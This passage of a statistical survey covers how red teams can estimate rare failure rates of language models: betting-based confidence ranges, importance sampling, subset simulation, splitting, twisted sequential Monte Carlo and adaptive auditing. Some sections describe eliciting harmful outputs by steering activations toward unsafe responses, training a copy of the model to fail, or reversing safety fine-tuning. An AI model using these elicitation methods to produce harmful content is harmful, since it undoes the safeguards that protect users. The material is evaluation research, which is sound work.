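Betting also works for teams that choose prompts from a pool, even if they never repeat one. *CELEUS* (2026) applies it to language model benchmarks. Each round's score comes from Farquhar and colleagues' plain estimator, adjusted with a second model's predictions for the untested items. The expected score is still the pool's failure rate whatever happened in earlier rounds, so a gambler can bet on it. Every untested item is at least 40% as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform sampling, which caps the weights.

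The evaluator chooses a target precision and stops when the range is narrow enough. For a 95% range with a width of 0.05, the median number of labels across six pairs of predicting and tested models was:

| Benchmark | Items in pool | Standard betting, uniform sampling | CELEUS, uniform sampling without predictions | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
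| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full CELEUS method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than standard betting. Much of that saving came from how CELEUS constructs its scores and ranges. With uniform sampling and no predictions, it still needed 37% to 46% fewer labels. Adding predictions and guided selection reduced the number still needed by a further 18% to 37%.

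The paper also tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups similar items and stops once its interval is narrow enough. Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes fixed groups, but in practice it forms the groups from the same results it then analyses. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. CELEUS's range keeps its guarantee when the stopping point is chosen from the data, but the paper warns that its single best estimate, which uses the levelled weights, may then be biased.

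For rare failures, the size of the pool is again the main obstacle. CELEUS widens its range to allow for the difference between the pool and the population it came from. With the paper's settings, this adds about 0.6 percentage points in each direction for the 68,221 items of SST-2, and would add 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million prompts, even if the team tested only a few thousand of them. This allowance also comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so a calculation suited to rare events could make it smaller. But no method can exclude a failure rate of 0.001 at 95% confidence using a random pool of fewer than about 3,000 prompts, because more than 5% of such pools would contain no failures.

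Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built confidence sequences for Wu and colleagues' setting, where records from older models are used to predict how a new one will answer each question. They found the same conflict between searching and betting as in the campaign without failures. If the selection rule gives some questions a very small probability, their potential weights are large, so the gambler must bet cautiously and the range narrows slowly. Mixing in uniform sampling was meant to reduce this problem, but in some of their tests, uniform sampling alone gave narrower ranges than the adaptive rules.

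## How have adaptive estimates of rare failures been built for language models?

Most estimators built for language models avoid weighting a search while it is still learning. Some finish the search before estimating, and others have the search sample only from part of D. Many also estimate r(x), the chance that a response to one fixed prompt is a failure, rather than p.

### Finishing the search first

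The simplest design is the frozen proposal, in which only fresh draws made after the search count towards the estimate. Those draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution, so the estimate is exactly unbiased whatever the search found. But the team can't discard a fresh batch because the answer looks wrong and then adjust the proposal, because the draws would again influence the correction applied to them.

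Angell and colleagues built their unsafe proposal from the target model. They took the difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the activations while the model wrote, which makes harmful responses more likely. They could adjust the strength of this addition, how many tokens the altered model writes before the original takes over, and how much of the original's token probabilities to mix in. They chose these settings in a pilot on 10% of the 313 harmful requests, then drew 1,000 new responses to each request.

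The mixing here protects less well against large weights than a defensive mixture does, because it happens separately at every token. With an even mix, no single token's ratio can exceed 2, but over 50 tokens the weight can reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Switching to the original model early limits the weights more, since every later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

Angell and colleagues estimated the true failure rate for each request from 10,000 ordinary responses. Their method matched these estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But ten failures in 10,000 responses only narrow the true rate to between 0.0005 and 0.0018, and the comparison left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 responses. The comparison therefore can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one request to Llama-3.1-8B. One reworded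 version of that request had an estimated failure probability of 0.28, so even an accurate r(x) for a single wording may differ greatly from p.

Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, also keeps the prompt fixed. It trains a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, using a smooth signal that is available even before any failure has occurred. This is an advantage over steering, which needs examples of the failure to find the steering direction. The final estimate uses fresh samples from the trained copy and is unbiased.

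Yang and colleagues chose more than 300 events whose reference probabilities they could establish independently, down to 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. On GPT-2, after training, estimates from 128 samples each had a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. These estimates are rough, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly have contained no failures. The events are much simpler than most of what a red team looks for.

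*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE)* starts from two versions of a model, before and after safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the probability of every next token. ALE reverses that change, then goes further in the same direction until failures become common. How far it goes is set by measuring how much the altered model's text differs from the base model's, which requires no judge. ALE then draws a fresh batch of up to about 1,000 responses for judging.

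ALE makes two estimates from this batch. The first is the weighted average, which is unbiased, as before. The second extrapolates from the amplified model back to the safe, fine-tuned one, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with amplification. The slope equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures change with amplification, so ALE can estimate it from the same batch. In the main example, 124 of 1,024 responses (0.121) failed at 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.6 per step, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 0.00002.

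The extrapolated estimate is neither unbiased nor consistent in general, because sampling more responses at one point doesn't test whether the line stays straight. Even so, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵. Weighting was more accurate for short code that could fail in only one way. Extrapolation avoided the large errors that weighting made on longer code, where failures took several forms and amplification did not always reproduce them.

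The extrapolation can also be wrong when a model has several forms of failure. Suppose one form has a rate of 0.00001 in the safe model and becomes ten times as common with each step, while another stays at 0.0001. After four steps, the growing form is a thousand times as common as the constant one. The extrapolated rate is then about 0.00001, one eleventh of the true rate. The weighted average is still unbiased, but a batch of 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of including a failure of the constant form.

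### Counting the search rounds too

A team that records its proposals can use the samples from its search in the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates how often simulated control systems fail under random disturbances. In each round, the method draws a batch of disturbances from the current proposal, stores each result with its weight under that proposal, and refits the proposal. The estimate averages the weighted results from all rounds. The round-by-round proof covers this design, so the estimate is exactly unbiased when the number of rounds is fixed.

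Wu and Hilton's batch sampler pools its rounds in the same way and searches over prompts from D. ARC explains that the sampler uses gradients to find which tokens make the rare output more likely, treating each position in the prompt separately. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest outputs, samplers that search over prompts, such as this one, often find no prompt that produces them, and the estimate is then zero.

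### Levels of severity

Subset simulation, which engineers have long used to estimate the chance that a structure fails, tracks probability without dividing by a proposal. It needs a severity score for each response instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a failure is a score of at least τ, and choose lower levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ₋₁ < τ. Every response that reaches L₂ has also reached L₁, so

P(score ≥ L₂) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁).

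Applying the same step at every level gives the product formula

p = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ τ | score ≥ Lₘ₋₁).

A probability of one in 10,000 becomes four factors of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate.

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, applies this to prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses them to pick 40 points in the space where a second model, the surrogate, represents its vocabulary. Each point becomes the nearest token, and the 40 tokens form the prompt. A failure is either a response of at least 20,000 tokens or one that repeats itself almost completely. The search has four steps:

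1. Draw 1,000 prompts from D and score the target's responses.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Change the random numbers behind the kept prompts slightly, accepting changes at a rate that preserves D and rejecting any that drop below the level. This produces 900 new prompts, which join the 100.
4. Raise the level and repeat, until at least a tenth of the prompts produce failures. Then count the failures.

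Every completed level contributes a factor of 0.1, and the last factor is the share of failures in the final set. The longest runs had four stages, such as this one for repetition in Qwen3-14B:

| Stage | Repetition score required | Share of prompts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.41 |

The product is 0.00041, from 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found one or two failures with that many.

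Eshra and colleagues ran 40 such evaluations on ten open-weight models, and all of them reached the failure threshold within four stages. In 16 evaluations, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced failures, so the team reported the raw rate. Phi-4-reasoning failed on all 200. The two frontier models produced overlong responses much less often. The estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting. In nearly every long GPT-5.4 response, hidden reasoning used the whole budget, so the user would have received no text.

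The figures depend heavily on the artificial D. With the same surrogate for all ten open-weight models, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.0013 to 1. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, changing the surrogate changed the probability from 0.545 to 0.0093. Both figures are valid, since a new surrogate means a new D and therefore a new p, but the difference is a good reason to heed the warning that these are not deployment rates. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that these prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary traffic.

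Eshra and colleagues used direct sampling as ground truth to check RARETRAP in four configurations. In all four, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The team claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by that comparison, so the method's accuracy for much rarer failures is still unknown.

### When failures have no severity score

Response length is an obvious severity score, but there is no obvious measure of how close a conversation came to a harmful answer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from labelled examples, using the internal representations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The resulting "ruler" measures how close a new case is to the known failures, and subset simulation uses this score to define its levels.

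Their D is an imagined population of users, a fraction η of whom are trying to break the model's safety rules. A high score on the ruler doesn't always mean a real failure, so the team multiplies the estimated probability of a high score by a correction:

precision/recall = P(failure | high score)/P(high score | failure).

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(failure)/P(high score), so multiplying it by P(high score) gives the probability of a real failure. The labelled data used for the correction must therefore already contain much of the information needed to estimate that probability.

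The best ruler's mean relative error was 2.6% over five conversation turns and values of η down to 0.001. On a second kind of attack, the error was 2.93% after the team refitted the correction. These figures are less precise than they look, because the reference probabilities were uncertain by about ±28% on average. Direct sampling could provide a better ground truth in a test on misclassified images of handwritten digits. In that test, the mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than with conventional subset simulation.

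Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for runs that may stop at any level. They divide the running estimate by the true probability of the level it has reached. If this ratio is never expected to rise, then by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee limits only overestimates, so an estimate could be a thousand times too low without violating it.

SCARCE records the same factor, typically 0.1, at each intermediate level, and the proof also assumes that the true factor is never smaller. This assumption is doubtful because a level set from a random sample will be slightly too high about half the time, which makes the true factor smaller than the recorded one. Wang and colleagues report that their experiments satisfied the assumption, but the method does not ensure this.

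### Why choosing levels from the samples adds bias

The same random placement of levels can bias the estimate itself. Suppose the method draws N independent prompts and keeps the k with the highest scores, so it records the first factor as k/N. Let U be the actual probability that a new prompt from D reaches the chosen level. Even if everything after this point works perfectly, the later levels estimate p/U and not p/(k/N). The expected estimate is therefore

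(k/N) · p · E[1/U].

If no two scores are equal, the result depends on exactly where the method puts the level:

- At the lowest score it keeps, E[1/U] = N/(k − 1), so the expected estimate is p · k/(k − 1), which is too high.
- At the highest score it discards, E[1/U] = N/k, so the expected estimate is exactly p. (This ignores the small chance that the level overshoots the failure threshold.)

When 100 of 1,000 prompts are kept, the first choice adds about 1% to the estimate per level. This hardly matters, because a four-stage run like the one in the table would have a standard error of about 17% even with independent draws. If only two prompts were kept, the same choice would double the estimate. Subset simulation is therefore not exactly unbiased, but it is normally consistent because the bias shrinks as N grows.

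Ties, where many responses have the same length, can cause larger errors. They can arise, for instance, when different random numbers produce the same prompt. If 35% of the prompts reach the chosen level but the method records a factor of 0.1, that factor is 3.5 times too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that they don't correct for this bias.

Later levels also depend on the survivors of earlier ones. The new prompts start as small changes to old ones, so if none of the first 100 survivors belong to a family of failures, the chains may never reach that family. This is under-coverage again, and even a perfect choice of levels wouldn't prevent it.

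### Splitting schemes that are exactly unbiased

Splitting uses the same product of levels but replaces the small changes with fresh continuations. It works for anything that develops step by step at random, including text that a model writes one token at a time. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that a broad class of these schemes is exactly unbiased, even though the levels come from the samples. In the basic version:

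1. Generate N complete paths and record the highest score that each one reaches along the way.
2. Set the level at the k-th lowest of these scores, and discard every path that never exceeds it, including all ties.
3. Replace each discarded path by copying a random survivor up to the moment it first exceeded the level, then generating the rest afresh.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the share of paths that actually survived, and repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold. The last factor is the share of paths that end in failure.

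The level is a discarded score, as in the unbiased case above, and counting the number of paths that actually survive handles ties. The result holds for any score and any number of paths. A bad score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Parulekar and Liu's search among activations is also a splitting method, but it lacks this guarantee because it relies on a fitted model of those activations. They tested it on the same kind of rare outputs as Wu and Hilton. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it beat the best earlier activation-based method in one- and four-layer models and roughly matched it in two-layer models. The earlier method could still do better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate.

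### Reallocating effort between partial responses

A judge normally scores a complete response, but splitting requires choosing between unfinished ones. The ideal guide would be the chance that a partial response becomes a failure. Yang and colleagues point out that computing this chance means summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. Practical methods therefore use an approximate guide and choose weights that cancel its errors.

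Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method from physics in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The target model writes many responses to one prompt at once, each starting with an equal share of the probability. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts the unfinished responses into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose three of four responses look ordinary and one looks promising. The method might continue two from each group. The two ordinary ones then share 3/4 of the probability, and the two copies of the promising one share 1/4.

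This is exactly unbiased. If a response has weight w in a group with total weight W, and the group gets n continuations, the response is copied n · w/W times on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is still w. This holds however the groups are formed, so the grouping can use anything learned so far.

The grouping matters a great deal for precision. On one story prompt for a 33-million-parameter model, the reference probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues compared methods that each used 14,336 samples, over 40 runs:

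| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score alone | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steered proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ |

The best grouping used the model's internal representations at first, then switched to the toxicity score once there was enough text to judge. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a spread of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the best version was about as precise as plain sampling with roughly twice as many samples. All the other versions in the table did worse than plain sampling. The averages don't separate the methods well. The reference value is based on about 13 failures in a million samples, so it is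 uncertain by more than a quarter.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested harmful requests on larger models, using 1,024 samples per run and taking reference rates from 10,000 direct samples. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B with a reference rate of 0.0025, the weighted ensemble's estimates averaged 0.0031 and the steered proposal's averaged 0.0057, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no failures. There were only five runs, so the ranking is tentative. For a more common failure, with a reference rate of 0.026, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied about as much as those from plain sampling would.

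The weighted ensemble did clearly better when the definition of failure changed after sampling. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Reusing the old samples, one weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 0.000285, while both rival methods gave about 0.00012. The rival methods' proposals concentrate on the original kind of failure, so they rarely sample the cases that a looser definition adds. The weighted ensemble is therefore useful for a red team whose judge may later change its standards.

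### Guides that estimate the chance of failure

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024) develops twisted sequential Monte Carlo for language models. The method trains a guide, called a twist, that assigns each partial response a positive number meant to approximate its chance of ending in the desired way. It copies partial responses in proportion to these numbers and later divides by them.

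Suppose 99% of responses to a prompt open normally and then fail with probability 0.0001, while 1% open oddly and fail with probability 0.1. The true failure probability is 0.0011. An inaccurate twist gives the normal openings 0.0001 but the odd ones only 0.01, ten times too little. The calculation is as follows:

1. The average twist is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002.
2. After copying in proportion to the twists, about half the responses have odd openings.
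3. Dividing each failure by its twist gives an average of about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5.
4. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0002 × 5.5, or 0.0011.

*Foresight* (2026), which trains twists for rare events in general, states that any positive twist leaves the estimate unbiased. Calculating the probability directly from the same trained classifier would give a biased estimate whenever the classifier was miscalibrated. But the twist has to be fixed before the final run. Training it also requires examples of failures, as Yang and colleagues note, and these may be hard to find if failures are rare.

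A 2026 extension, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, combines twists with rising levels. Eshra and colleagues list it among the methods for handling randomness in responses. As with subset simulation, the estimate is exactly unbiased when the levels and twists are fixed in advance, but choosing levels from the current samples generally requires a special construction, such as Bréhier and colleagues', to keep it unbiased.

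In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample complete responses with a Markov chain that favours extreme scores. Such estimates are generally biased but converge to the true value as the chain gets longer. Their experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model. They used plain sampling as the reference, which produces too few extreme scores to check the far tail. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found none of them. They attribute this to the method's small local changes, which rarely lead from one isolated kind of failure to another.

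### Where a red team's prompts can be used

These designs use a red team's finds in different ways, depending on what they sample:

| Design | Target | Estimate | Possible use of the red team's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted search rounds | prompts from D | exactly unbiased | count directly, if the team logged its proposals |
| Frozen proposal over prompts | prompts from D | exactly unbiased | shape the proposal |
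| Subset simulation | prompts from D | consistent | train the severity score |
| Steered or retrained model | responses to one prompt | exactly unbiased | choose which prompts to study |
| ALE's extrapolation | responses to one prompt | neither | choose which prompts to study |
| Weighted ensemble | responses to one prompt | exactly unbiased | choose prompts and define the groups |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | responses to one prompt | exactly unbiased with a fixed twist | choose prompts and train the twist |

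The easiest option for a team with poor records is to fix the proposal distribution before sampling. The team could train a model on every prompt that worked, mix in some draws from D, and then draw new samples, as long as someone can compute D(x) for the new prompts.

Adding the red team's prompts to the survivors in subset simulation would be a mistake, because the survivors have to represent D above the current level and prompts that an attacker selected do not. RARETRAP couldn't accept most of them anyway, because its 200 random numbers can produce only certain strings of 40 tokens. Using the red team's prompts to train the severity score beforehand is safer, since the score then only guides the search. SCARCE also uses its score to define the event, so it needs the correction for precision and recall.

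A method for a single prompt can also become part of an estimate of p. If r̂(x) is an unbiased estimate of r(x), a red team can give each prompt the score

r̂(x) · D(x)/q(x | history).

For any given history, its expected value is Σ D(x) · r(x) = p, so the round-by-round proof still applies. Whether this helps depends on how much of the randomness is between prompts and how much is between responses to the same prompt. Suppose every prompt produces a failure one time in 10,000. A team that samples one response to each of 10,000 prompts expects to see one failure. If it instead samples 500 responses to each of 20 prompts, Angell and colleagues' results suggest that it could get a usable estimate for all 20. But if r(x) varies as much between prompts as it did between their reworded requests, 20 prompts are far too few to represent D.

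Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensembles only on responses, but their proof works for any text that a model writes token by token. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model that imitates ordinary users. If that model served as D, a team could treat each prompt and its response as one text and split it at any point, without computing D(x). The red team's finds could help define the groups, and a misleading group would only make the estimate less precise. The estimate would describe the simulated users, so its relevance to deployment would depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

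## What can be said when the attacker's choice rule is unknown?

Human red-teamers and some commercial attacker models leave no record of their proposal distributions, which are needed to compute importance weights. The evaluator then has only a list of prompts and verdicts, and perhaps the probability of each prompt under D.

### Why no formula works for every attacker

No formula can turn every such list into an estimate of p that is unbiased whatever proposal q the attacker used. Suppose an attacker sends the same prompt, x₀, in every round, and the model always responds to a prompt in the same way. Every campaign then produces the same list, so the formula always returns the same number, which must equal p if the formula is unbiased. But another model could respond identically to x₀, differently to every other prompt, and have a different failure probability. The formula would give both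 models the same estimate, so it would be biased for at least one of them.

This attacker breaks the support condition, so importance sampling would fail too. However, the formula still fails if q has to give every prompt a positive probability. Write T(x, f(x)) for the estimate after one draw. Its expected value is

Σ q(x) · T(x, f(x)),

which is linear in q. (With n draws, it is a polynomial in the values of q.) If the number of possible prompts is finite, the expected value changes smoothly as q concentrates on x₀. A formula that was unbiased for every q with full support would therefore also be unbiased in the limit, where the attacker sends only x₀, and that is impossible.

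The bias can be large well before that limit. Suppose an attacker draws type A with probability 0.9999 and types B and C with probability 0.00005 each. One model fails only on C, so p = 0.01, and another fails on both B and C, so p = 0.10. In 100 draws, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of trying B, and if it doesn't, the list is the same for both models. If the formula's estimates always lie between 0 and 1, its expected values for the two models differ by at most 0.005, while the true values differ by 0.09. The bias is therefore more than 0.04 for at least one model.

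Importance weights avoid this problem because they use q as well as the list. Survey statisticians also define unbiased estimates in terms of known selection probabilities. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, assume a known sampling design in which every unit has a positive chance πᵢ of inclusion. They prove that when the units are yes-or-no verdicts, the worst-case squared error of any unbiased estimate of the total is at least ¼ · Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ. A prompt with an even chance of inclusion adds 0.25 to this bound, and a prompt with a chance of one in 10,000 adds about 2,500. So even if the evaluator knows the design, the worst-case squared error grows without limit as any prompt's chance of inclusion approaches zero.

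The team might instead try to estimate q from how often each prompt appears. If the attacker drew prompt x in nₓ of n rounds, the estimated proposal is nₓ/n. Putting this into the weighted average gives

(1/n) · Σ nₓ · D(x)/(nₓ/n) = Σ D(x),

summed over the distinct failing prompts in the list. The repeat counts cancel, and with them all the information about the attacker. The result is simply the total D-probability of the failures it found.

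### What the finds prove by themselves

That total is a lower bound on p, because the failures found so far can't be more probable than all failures together. The bound holds for any attacker and any stopping rule, and it needs no confidence level. It requires correct verdicts and, for now, fixed responses.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses the general version of this argument, which sets every unobserved value to its lowest possible value and then to its highest. In its example, three of six units have known values of 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the other three could be anything from 0 to 1. The population mean must then lie between 0.05 and 0.55. The true mean is 0.417, while the mean of the known values is 0.1. A narrower range requires an assumption about how far the unobserved units differ from the observed ones, which random sampling can justify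 but an attacker's choices can't.

For single strings, the lower bound is usually tiny. Suppose D gives each token of a 50-token prompt a probability of one in ten. Each prompt then has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and finding a million distinct failing prompts proves only that p is at least 10⁻⁴⁴.

The bound is far more useful for a fixed pool, where each prompt counts for 1/N. If a red team finds 30 distinct failures in a pool of 10,000, the pool's failure rate is at least 0.003, however the team chose which prompts to try. If the pool is a random sample from D, the usual binomial calculation gives 0.0021 as a 95% lower confidence bound on p. The confidence level still holds after a selective search because counting any failures the team missed would only raise this bound.

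When responses are random, one failure shows only that r(x), the chance of failure on that prompt, is above zero. But the same argument applies to responses, so the total probability of the distinct failing responses found for a prompt is a lower bound on r(x). *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response obeys a given rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) lists possible outputs with the probability the model gives each one, and treats the remaining probability as unresolved. Multiplying D(x) by a lower bound on r(x) for each prompt and adding the results gives a lower bound on p.

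A team could also assume a limit on how selective the attacker was. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) deals with samples whose selection probabilities nobody knows. It notes that the sample mean converges to the wrong value if those probabilities are related to the outcome, and a red team creates this relationship on purpose. Suppose the weights of any two prompts differ by at most a factor of k. In a long campaign with hit rate h, p must then lie between

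h/(h + k(1 − h)) and kh/(kh + 1 − h).

The uniform attacker in the toy example has a hit rate of one third. Assuming that the weights differ by at most a factor of k = 10 gives a range of 0.05 to 0.83 for the failure rate. This range excludes the true value of 0.01 because the weights differ by a factor of 90. Assuming k = 90 gives a range of 0.006 to 0.98, which includes the true value but is so wide that it is almost useless.

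### Choosing the topic but not the prompt

A family of prompts can have a lot of probability under D even if each prompt in it has very little. If a family S has probability D(S), then p is at least D(S) times the failure rate within S. Measuring that failure rate requires drawing prompts from S according to D, but the idea of trying S can come from any source.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, built an audit in which the auditor picks a group of prompts each round. The group must make up at least a share ε of D, but the auditor can use any reasoning and all earlier results to choose it. The model is then tested on a random prompt from that group, drawn according to D. For example, a human red-teamer could name a topic and let software pick a random logged prompt about it. Nobody has to compute D(x) or know why the red-teamer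 chose the topic. For a topic that makes up 5% of the log, the software has to look through about 20 logged prompts for each test.

The audit tests two null hypotheses, where q* is the success rate that the model must reach:

- The model's null hypothesis is that every group with a share of at least ε has a success rate of at least q*.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, from some round within a budget of m onwards, the auditor picks only groups with success rates below q*.

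To test the model's null hypothesis, the auditor bets against it. The simplest bet compares the probability of each verdict under a success rate of q* with its probability under a lower rate, q* − δ. With q* = 0.83 and δ = 0.20, a failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18, and a success multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. The expected factor is 1 if the group's true success rate is 0.83, and less than 1 if the rate is higher. The wealth is therefore an e-process, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 if the hypothesis is true. Four failures in a row are enough to reach 20. Against a group that succeeds half the time, reaching 20 typically takes about 12 tests.

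Zhou and colleagues improve this bet by estimating the lower success rate from earlier verdicts instead of fixing it. They also divide the stake among bets that start in different rounds, so that losses while the auditor is still learning matter less. In their experiments, the version with both changes detected failures more often than the other adaptive methods.

### What a rejection implies about p

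If the auditor rejects the model's null hypothesis, then with 95% confidence some group makes up at least ε of D and fails more than 1 − q* of the time. The failures in that group alone have a total probability above ε(1 − q*), so

p > ε(1 − q*).

With ε = 0.05 and q* = 0.83, this gives p > 0.0085.

For a model with fixed responses, the reverse is also true as long as no single prompt is very common. Zhou and colleagues allow any set of prompts to count as a group. If p is above 0.0085, some group makes up 5% of D and contains failures with a total probability above 0.0085. The model's null hypothesis is then equivalent to p being at most 0.0085. This equivalence does not hold when responses are random. A model that fails 10% of the time on every prompt has p = 0.10, but no group has a success rate below 0.83.

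A red team that can name a narrow topic can prove a much smaller bound with very few queries. Suppose q* = 0.5, ε = 0.0001, and the model fails on every prompt about some topic. If the auditor bets on a success rate of zero, each failure doubles the auditor's wealth, so five in a row multiply it by 32 and prove that p is above 0.00005. Finding five random prompts on the topic takes about 50,000 logged prompts, but the target has to answer only five. (A single success would leave the auditor with nothing.)

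The guarantee holds only if the red-teamer doesn't hand-pick prompts within the group. Suppose a model with fixed responses fails on 0.8% of D, so the model's null hypothesis is true. The model then fails on at most 16% of random draws from any group that makes up 5% of D. But a red-teamer who picks known failures from the group would see a failure every time, and would wrongly reject the hypothesis after four prompts.

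### The audit in practice

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated verdicts on 448 graduate-level science questions, with q* = 0.85 and at most 250 tests. They made the simulated model weak at chemistry, with success rates of 0.25 to 0.40 in the most severe case and 0.60 to 0.77 in the mildest. Over 100 repetitions of each case, auditors that learned from earlier verdicts substantially outperformed those that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could detect it in 15 to 25 tests. When the model had no weak group, no method reported one.

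But the auditor in this experiment did not follow the rule about random draws. According to the appendix, it usually tested the question with the lowest predicted success rate and then removed it from the pool. One question is about 0.2% of the pool, below the required 5%. In the case without a weak group, every question had a success probability of at least 0.85, so no choice of questions could have favoured a false alarm. The lack of false alarms therefore doesn't show that this shortcut is safe.

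The team also audited a real system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 2,268 of its answers in 28 categories. Its answers matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The auditor wasn't given these figures, but it learned from the text to sample the weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

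This experiment shows that an auditor can find weak groups quickly, but the implied bound on p is loose. The system's error rate was known to be 12%, while a rejection proves only that it is above 0.85%. A failing group containing 5% of the dataset was also certain to exist, because the dataset had about 270 wrong answers, enough to fill such a group twice.

### Why the audit can't pass a model early

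The auditor can reject the model's null hypothesis at any time, but has to wait until round m to declare that the model has passed. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, any valid test has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass. The proof compares two auditors:

1. Take an auditor that picks acceptable groups in round m and later, so the audit should end in a pass.
2. Imagine another auditor that picks the same groups before round m, but only failing groups from then on. For this auditor, a pass would be an error.
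3. Before round m, both auditors get the same results with the same probabilities. A test that wrongly passes the model at most 5% of the time for one auditor can therefore pass it at most 5% of the time for the other.

From round m, the auditor places the opposite bet, which wins when the chosen groups do well. A pass means only that at least one group the auditor chose from round m onwards met the standard. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed models with a weakness in chemistry, because their strategies had little power to detect it.

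Another theorem in the paper shows that a pass would certify the whole model if the budget grew without limit and the auditor were certain to converge on a failing group whenever one exists. In theory, an auditor can do this by sampling at random from D and learning to predict the success rate of every prompt. But a team that doesn't know how its attacker chooses prompts can't show that the attacker is certain to do so.

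The results also apply only to the distribution the prompts came from. If the auditor writes new prompts because no log exists, a rejection shows that the model fails on some group the generator produces, but that group may be rarer than ε among real users. The bound of ε(1 − q*) then applies to the generator's distribution instead of D.

### Counting a campaign as one trial

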